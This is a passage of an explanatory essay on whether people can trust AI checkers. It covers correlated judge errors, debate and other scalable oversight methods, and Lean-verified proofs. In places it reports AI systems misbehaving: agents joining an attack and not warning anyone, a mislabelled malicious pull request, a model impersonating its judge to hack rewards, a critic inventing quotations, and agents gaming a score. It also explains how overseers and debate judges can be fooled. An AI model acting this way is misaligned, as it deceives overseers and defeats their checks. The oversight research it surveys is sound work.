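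The same distinction applies to the findings about the Hugging Face attack. The estimate that about 700 of 1,200 agents took part would change little if the AI analysts had misclassified a few dozen of them. The analysts' failure to find something is weaker evidence. A sweep for agents that tried to warn people about the attack found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. One warning that the sweep missed would overturn that result. The sweeps for deception found cases such as the mislabelled pull request, but Wijk and colleagues say the sweeps could have missed much clearer ones, especially if there were only a few.

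## Who checks the checker?

The Hugging Face investigators had a second AI analyst review the first one's account of the malicious pull request, and the second opinion was worse. They could tell because they knew enough about the episode to judge both. They did not know enough to do this for most of the records, and a third analyst's opinion would have needed checking too.

### The regress argument

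This difficulty is the start of an argument that people can never have good reason to trust an AI tool that examines other AI:

1. People use the tool because they cannot judge the model themselves.
2. To know whether the tool's verdict is right, they would have to judge the model, which they cannot do.
3. They can have another tool check the verdict, but then they need to know whether that tool is right.
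4. However many tools they add, the last one is always unchecked.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes the classic version of this problem for ordinary software. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the binary code a computer runs. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so programmers used an existing copy to compile each new version. Thompson changed the compiler so that it secretly added a password of his own whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and any compiler built from the clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them. Thompson concluded that you "can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".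 Nobody creates a language model's weights in that sense, so by his standard we could trust neither the model nor any AI that examines it.

Some technologists came to doubt that computers could ever be secure, but Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, demonstrated a defence. Suppose $A$ is the suspect compiler, $s$ is its source code, and $c(s,X)$ is the result of compiling $s$ with compiler $X$. The tester compiles $s$ with an unrelated compiler $T$, uses the result to compile $s$ again, and checks whether

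$$c(s,\,c(s,T)) = A .$$

If the two match bit for bit, $A$ contains nothing that is missing from its source. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. $T$ can be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick as $A$. To fool the test, an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. The test doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

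A trained model has no readable source code to compare with its weights, so this test doesn't apply directly to AI. But Wheeler's main idea still helps. A checker can have faults and still be useful, as long as they differ from the faults it is meant to find.

### Where the argument fails

People can often check an answer they could not have found, contrary to what the regress argument assumes. The researchers who traced Claude's Russian answers to faulty training examples could read those examples themselves, so they didn't have to trust the tool that gave them the idea. Similarly, if an AI reader reports that an agent deleted a test, it can cite the line in the transcript where it happened, and a person can check that line.

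A report that nothing is wrong is harder to check because it cites no line to look up, so someone would have to repeat the search. The argument is therefore stronger against an auditor that clears a model than against one that finds a fault.

It also fails where people know the answer in advance, as with the planted behaviours in AuditBench, because they can then score a tool without understanding how it works. But the known answers may themselves come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test set of 54 folders of code, of which human experts had scored only 15. A model calibrated on those 15 supplied the "correct" scores for the other 39, so for most of the set, a judge's accuracy meant its agreement with another model. Test sets can also become too easy. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench* that as models improve, their answers become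 more sophisticated and require stronger judges.

### Two checkers that miss the same faults

If people can't be sure of one checker, they can add another, but how much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time, since $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the faults, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

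$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%, of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 get past both checkers, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The added checker catches 90% of all faults but only 45% of those the other one missed.

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors by having 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true. After a correction for some models' habit of answering yes, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. When the researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its activations instead, the figure fell to 9.1%. It fell because the classifiers were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

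Pairing models from different families helped little. With one kind of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell but the share rose slightly. Under the formula, this share depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their correlation is 0.36, both will accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%. So choosing a more accurate checker may help more than choosing one from a different family.

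### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

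Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They started from a standard measure of agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are right or wrong together and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would be if their errors were independent. The two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would be right or wrong together 82% of the time if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 91%, so $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take account of how confident each model was. Similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers. If that continues, checkers will become less independent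 just as people come to depend on them more.

Those models are old by now, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with a newer panel that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

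$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2 .$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

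Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" were not clear mistakes. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 2.0 on a different task with fixed answers.

The panel did no better than its best member, though nobody can tell which member is best without known answers to check against. By contrast, the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, beat every individual judge, even though its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

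Some evidence from software also suggests that imperfect diversity is useful. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many programs had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one especially bad program, and voting couldn't help when two of the three shared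 a mistake.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared errors also distort AI judges' scores. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it accepts wrong answers that match it and rejects right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

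Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions, and the judges tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. On average, the correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to it was 0.84. Part of this correlation was due to accuracy, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

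Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is easy to overstate, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate bias from correct judgement. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

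*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI judges favoured their own answers more strongly when they recognised them. This bias can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with images and text, and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models.

A judge can correct some biases if it is asked to review its first verdict for them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), this raised one Gemma model's accuracy from 76% to 92% on a test of whether it favoured long answers. But someone has to know which bias to ask about. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that the judge's comparisons alone won't reveal this, because a judge that keeps choosing longer answers may be biased, or the longer answers may be better. A few trusted labels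 can help distinguish the two, as can showing the judge the same content presented in different ways.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an AI auditor has produced thousands of findings. A person checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and none is wrong. If the auditor's error rate were $p$, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 1%. The person can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for an error-free sample of $n$ findings, so 30 findings give a limit of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

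In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had first passed 200 random tests, which supports a claim that a program fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs. That limit held in the longer test, where the worst program failed on 1.05% of inputs. But 21 of the 48 failed at least once, so passing the first 200 tests did not prove that a program was correct.

The calculation also assumes that the person can recognise an error. If they notice only half of the auditor's errors, the limit doubles to 2%. If the same things fool them and the auditor, they learn nothing from the sample. This is a real danger, since people who researched GPT-4's wrong answers online often became more confident in them.

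Results from a sample also predict a checker's future accuracy only if future cases resemble the sample. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to spot false statements that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. A new version of the auditor or the target model may therefore need a new sample. Models have also deliberately misled people in experiments and in real use, so a checker's good results on test cases may not carry over to cases where it has a reason to deceive.

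Checking a sample of an auditor's findings can reveal false alarms but not the faults it missed. Measuring the miss rate requires cases with known faults. If an auditor catches all of 300 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below 1%, but its miss rate for other kinds remains unknown.

People can also use a sample to correct a judge's overall score. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 that people also marked, the judge passes 82% and the people pass 75%. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 73%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction worked out for one model may not suit another.

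*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The paper also shows that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time could still score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, which is enough to reverse the order of most leading models.

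### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies stops the regress by relying on an assumption that people may be able to test.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Real faults resemble the planted ones | Faults nobody has thought of |
| Human spot checks | People can recognise an error when they see one | Long or highly specialised work |
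| Checkers from different developers | The checkers make different mistakes | Questions that most models get wrong |
| A simpler, trusted model | It is good enough for the task and less likely to mislead | Subtle faults in a stronger model |
| Outputs that carry their own evidence | The evidence is easier to check than the answer was to find | Reports that nothing is wrong |

Human spot checks are hard to replace because they supply the trusted labels for most of the other remedies. They are also the most expensive, so it makes sense to use them where they reveal the most. For instance, people could use them to measure how often two checkers fail on the same cases, instead of assuming that models from different companies fail on different ones. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, both models in a pair accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false statements, depending on the pair. In Kohli's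 panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

The argument for a simpler model resembles Wheeler's for a simple second compiler, which has only one program to compile. He also recommends an old one, because it is unlikely to contain a trick aimed at a compiler that did not yet exist. An older AI model might have a similar advantage, and people have had longer to study it. But judging a stronger model's work is much harder than compiling one program, and Goel and colleagues found that similarity affected the scores given by small judges more than those given by large ones. A simple model is better suited to a narrow question, such as whether an agent changed the file used to score its work.

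Outputs that come with their own evidence require the least trust in the honesty or skill of whatever produced them. A formal proof is the strongest example, because a small program can check every step. Contradictions are another kind of evidence, and they take less work to obtain. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and this error can be detected without an answer key. However, a model that consistently gives the wrong answer to both will pass. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of the statements false.

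## Can people supervise AI whose work they cannot judge unaided?

People can often judge a single step of a 1,000-step argument that they couldn't judge as a whole. Scalable oversight methods use AI to reduce work people can't judge to questions they can. These methods include AI-written critiques, AI help for graders, and debate between two models. In weak-to-strong training, a related approach, developers expect the supervisor to make mistakes and try to train a strong model that doesn't copy them. Developers want better supervision mainly for reinforcement learning, where a model learns to fool its grader if the grader is easy to fool.

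### AI-written critiques

In the simplest method, a model writes an answer, a critic model lists possible flaws in it, and a person checks the list before grading the answer. This assumes that people can recognise a flaw more easily than they can find one.

The early experiments used models much weaker than today's. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people reported more flaws in every type of answer when they could see a model's critiques. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, but reports of serious flaws also increased. People took only slightly longer when they had the critiques.

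More objections help only if they are right, and critics also invent flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then compare critiques of the code. The contractors judged how comprehensive a critique was separately from whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks, since the same critique can catch a serious bug and make a false claim. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the critic in this study outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

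Newer models are better critics, but they still miss many flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed only in one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal, and their choice could depend on which one they read first. They favoured specific, conventional proposals even when the specific or conventional detail was the flaw. Real reviewers have a harder job because they have no sound version to compare with.

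### Helping the person who grades

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies AI assistance repeatedly:

1. People grade a model's work on tasks they can judge, and developers train the model on those grades.
2. The trained model helps people grade harder tasks, for example by checking the sources and calculations in a long report.
3. Developers use the new grades to train a stronger model, which helps with tasks that are harder still.

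Recursive reward modelling assumes that grading a task can be split into easier tasks, and that few errors pass from one generation of helpers to the next. If a helper tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is grading, the person may never learn of them. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank the method against debate for agents in real use.

Jain and colleagues tested a single round of assistance at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. The team ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people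 rate those sentences instead raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. The approach also needs some cases that people judge better than the AI does, and there may be none once the work is well beyond people's abilities.

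### A debate over 1,000 steps

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. The proposal assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a lie, because each side has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose Alice presents an argument of 1,000 steps, and Bob knows that step 618 is wrong. In each round, Alice states what her argument has established by the midpoint of the disputed steps, and Bob picks the half that he says contains the error. He picks steps 501 to 1,000, then 501 to 750, then 501 to 625, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has to decide only whether step 618 is right. An argument of $n$ steps takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a million steps would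 take about 20.

If Alice's argument is sound, Bob will end at a correct step and lose, whichever halves he picks. In either case, the side that is correct wins as long as the judge assesses that last step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people can get even a simple check wrong, so its guarantees allow for how often this happens.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example, in which an author defends a large change to a program against a critic. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces through the function, and the critic objects to one step that relies on a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use works differently. The judge can check the version without understanding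 the rest of the program.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the 1,000-step debate because he knew where the error was. If he knows only that there is an error somewhere, he has to pick halves at random. He will then reach the step with the error about once in 1,000 debates, and Alice will win the rest.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after running debates between people in 2020. They found that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After repeating this many times, the debater has an argument that rests on a large number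 of plausible claims, some of them false, and may not know which ones are false.

For example, a computer can quickly confirm that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater arguing that the number is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to attack.

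The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. A dishonest critic can therefore attack a correct argument by saying that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees many steps, nearly all of which check out.

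Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose any flaw that ruins it. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 30 random checks will find a wrong step about 96% of the time. If a single wrong step can ruin the argument, the same checks will find that step only 3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments too long and too fragile to pass this test.

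### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. In the last round, human judgement decides the debate.

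If Bob gives the chosen claim a probability $p$, Alice's reward has the form

$$s\,(z - p),$$

where $s$ is 1 if she says the estimate is too low and −1 if she says it is too high, and $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. Suppose Alice makes four claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. On average she gains nothing. If all four claims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.25 every time. So she profits from what she knows, but not from confusion.

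Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can make good enough estimates with little more computation than Alice uses, if each round involves only a few claims. Bob could also cast doubt on a correct argument by slightly underestimating the probability of every claim in it. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that if each claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, for some small number $\rho$.

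A conclusion that follows from most of the scientific literature can be stable. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. The 1,000-step argument is far more fragile. Both halves have to be right in every round, so $\rho$ is 2 each time. Over $d$ rounds of splitting, the proof guarantees an honest prover a payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/2,048 after ten rounds. In the proof, the computation Bob has to do grows with the square of the precision he needs, so a payoff that small multiplies his work by about four million, and checking all 1,000 steps would take less work.

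The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. Their result solves the problem for robust arguments, but not for the fragile ones that worried Barnes and Christiano. The proof also assumes idealised debaters, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in its main theorem.

### Debates in front of human judges

Experiments with debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, often a wrong one. Early results were mixed, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none in tasks where the judge could see everything. The difference suggested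 that debaters helped mainly by quoting evidence the judge lacked.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The 507 participants read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants chose between two statements before and after reading. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

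Debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of majority votes among several people who read a debate rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and group discussion after the debate did not raise it further. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the answers were given with that much confidence.

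So debate between modern models can correct people's mistaken beliefs, even without a hidden text. But guessing would have been right half the time, and a supervisor who is wrong more than 40% of the time would give a poor training signal.

People also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one debater used long-windedness, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (presenting information early so that it influences later judgement). These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show that any one trick worked alone.

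Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so those in an ordinary debate would probably be weaker. But training could make the problem worse, because it would reward a debater for any manipulation that wins.

### AI judges and training with debate

People can't judge the millions of answers a model produces in training, so a weaker AI often has to judge them instead. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate made no significant difference for most of the other AI judges.

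Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

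In all three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

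Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model through debate, as the 2018 proposal intended. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained to solve maths problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. When trained without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

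In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

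The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. Such limits are a crude remedy, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. The judge's verdicts stayed more accurate when the solver could reply.

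This result is the most encouraging so far, because the 2024 experiments did not test whether debate still works when training rewards players for fooling the judge. But it comes from maths problems with definite answers. In open-ended work, a critic would have more ways to mislead and the judge would have fewer facts to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

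### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a supervisor labels examples, with some mistakes, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, used weak models to stand in for human supervisors. The method assumes that the strong model can already do the task, so the labels only need to show it which task people want done. Its answers should then differ from the supervisor's where the supervisor is wrong. But it may instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

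Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to both people and AI. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student had four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

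Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Some agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified this. They could do so, and could calculate a PGR, because they had the correct labels. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see a score based on those labels each time. There would be no correct labels for work that no person can judge, so people would have to trust that a method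 developed on easier problems still worked.

### What happens as the gap in ability widens

All these methods depend on how far the supervisor lags behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which an overseer rated $g$ points below its opponent wins with probability

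$$\frac{1}{1+10^{\,g/400}} .$$

A player's chance of winning is 50% against an equal opponent, 24% against one rated 200 points higher, 9% against one rated 400 points higher and 1% against one rated 800 points higher. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating. Engels and colleagues took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

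| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. A judge who guessed between the two sides would also be right about half the time. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though those backdoors were no harder to spot. The models are from early 2025 or earlier, and the games are much simpler than real oversight, so the trends matter more than the exact percentages.

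The estimates already allow for bridging a wide gap in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, much as in recursive reward modelling. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the American safety standard for nuclear reactors, which requires a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year.

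## Can mathematical proof take the place of understanding?

People can trust an argument they don't understand if a computer has checked every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Alpöge instead posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read the code.

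The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof", so they were certain the proof was right before mathematicians had explained how it worked.

If researchers could prove in the same way that an AI model never does something harmful, they wouldn't need to understand the model. But they would have to state exactly what "harmful" means and find a proof about a network with billions of weights.

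### What the computer checks and what people still read

Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules and a few axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not the author was honest. People have to trust only the kernel, which helps to avoid needing another checker for every checker.

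Kernels can have bugs too. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), mentions a past flaw in Lean's official kernel that developers fixed within four hours. To guard against such flaws, people exported the Riemann proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several independently written kernels. One took 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. Two of the kernels come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

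Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. The results came from the kernels, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file, so Claude's involvement is less worrying than it would be if the evidence were its opinion of the proof.

A kernel can't tell whether the theorem means what people think it means. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis amounts to this, for every complex number $s$:

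$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\mathrm{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. The second condition excludes the already known zeros. The third excludes the point where $\zeta$ is infinite, because Lean has to assign $\zeta$ a value even there. If the statement mistakenly included a condition that no number can meet, it would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a worthless proof of it.

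Number theorists and Lean experts had vetted this statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before the proof appeared. The proof could still have changed a definition somewhere in its 17 million lines. So the community put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

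The release also proves three statements about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These statements had to be formulated for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that in two of them, replacing a strict inequality with one that allows equality would let in real exceptions and make the statement false. So people still have to read about twenty lines carefully, but not the other 17 million.

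### Passing bounds through a network

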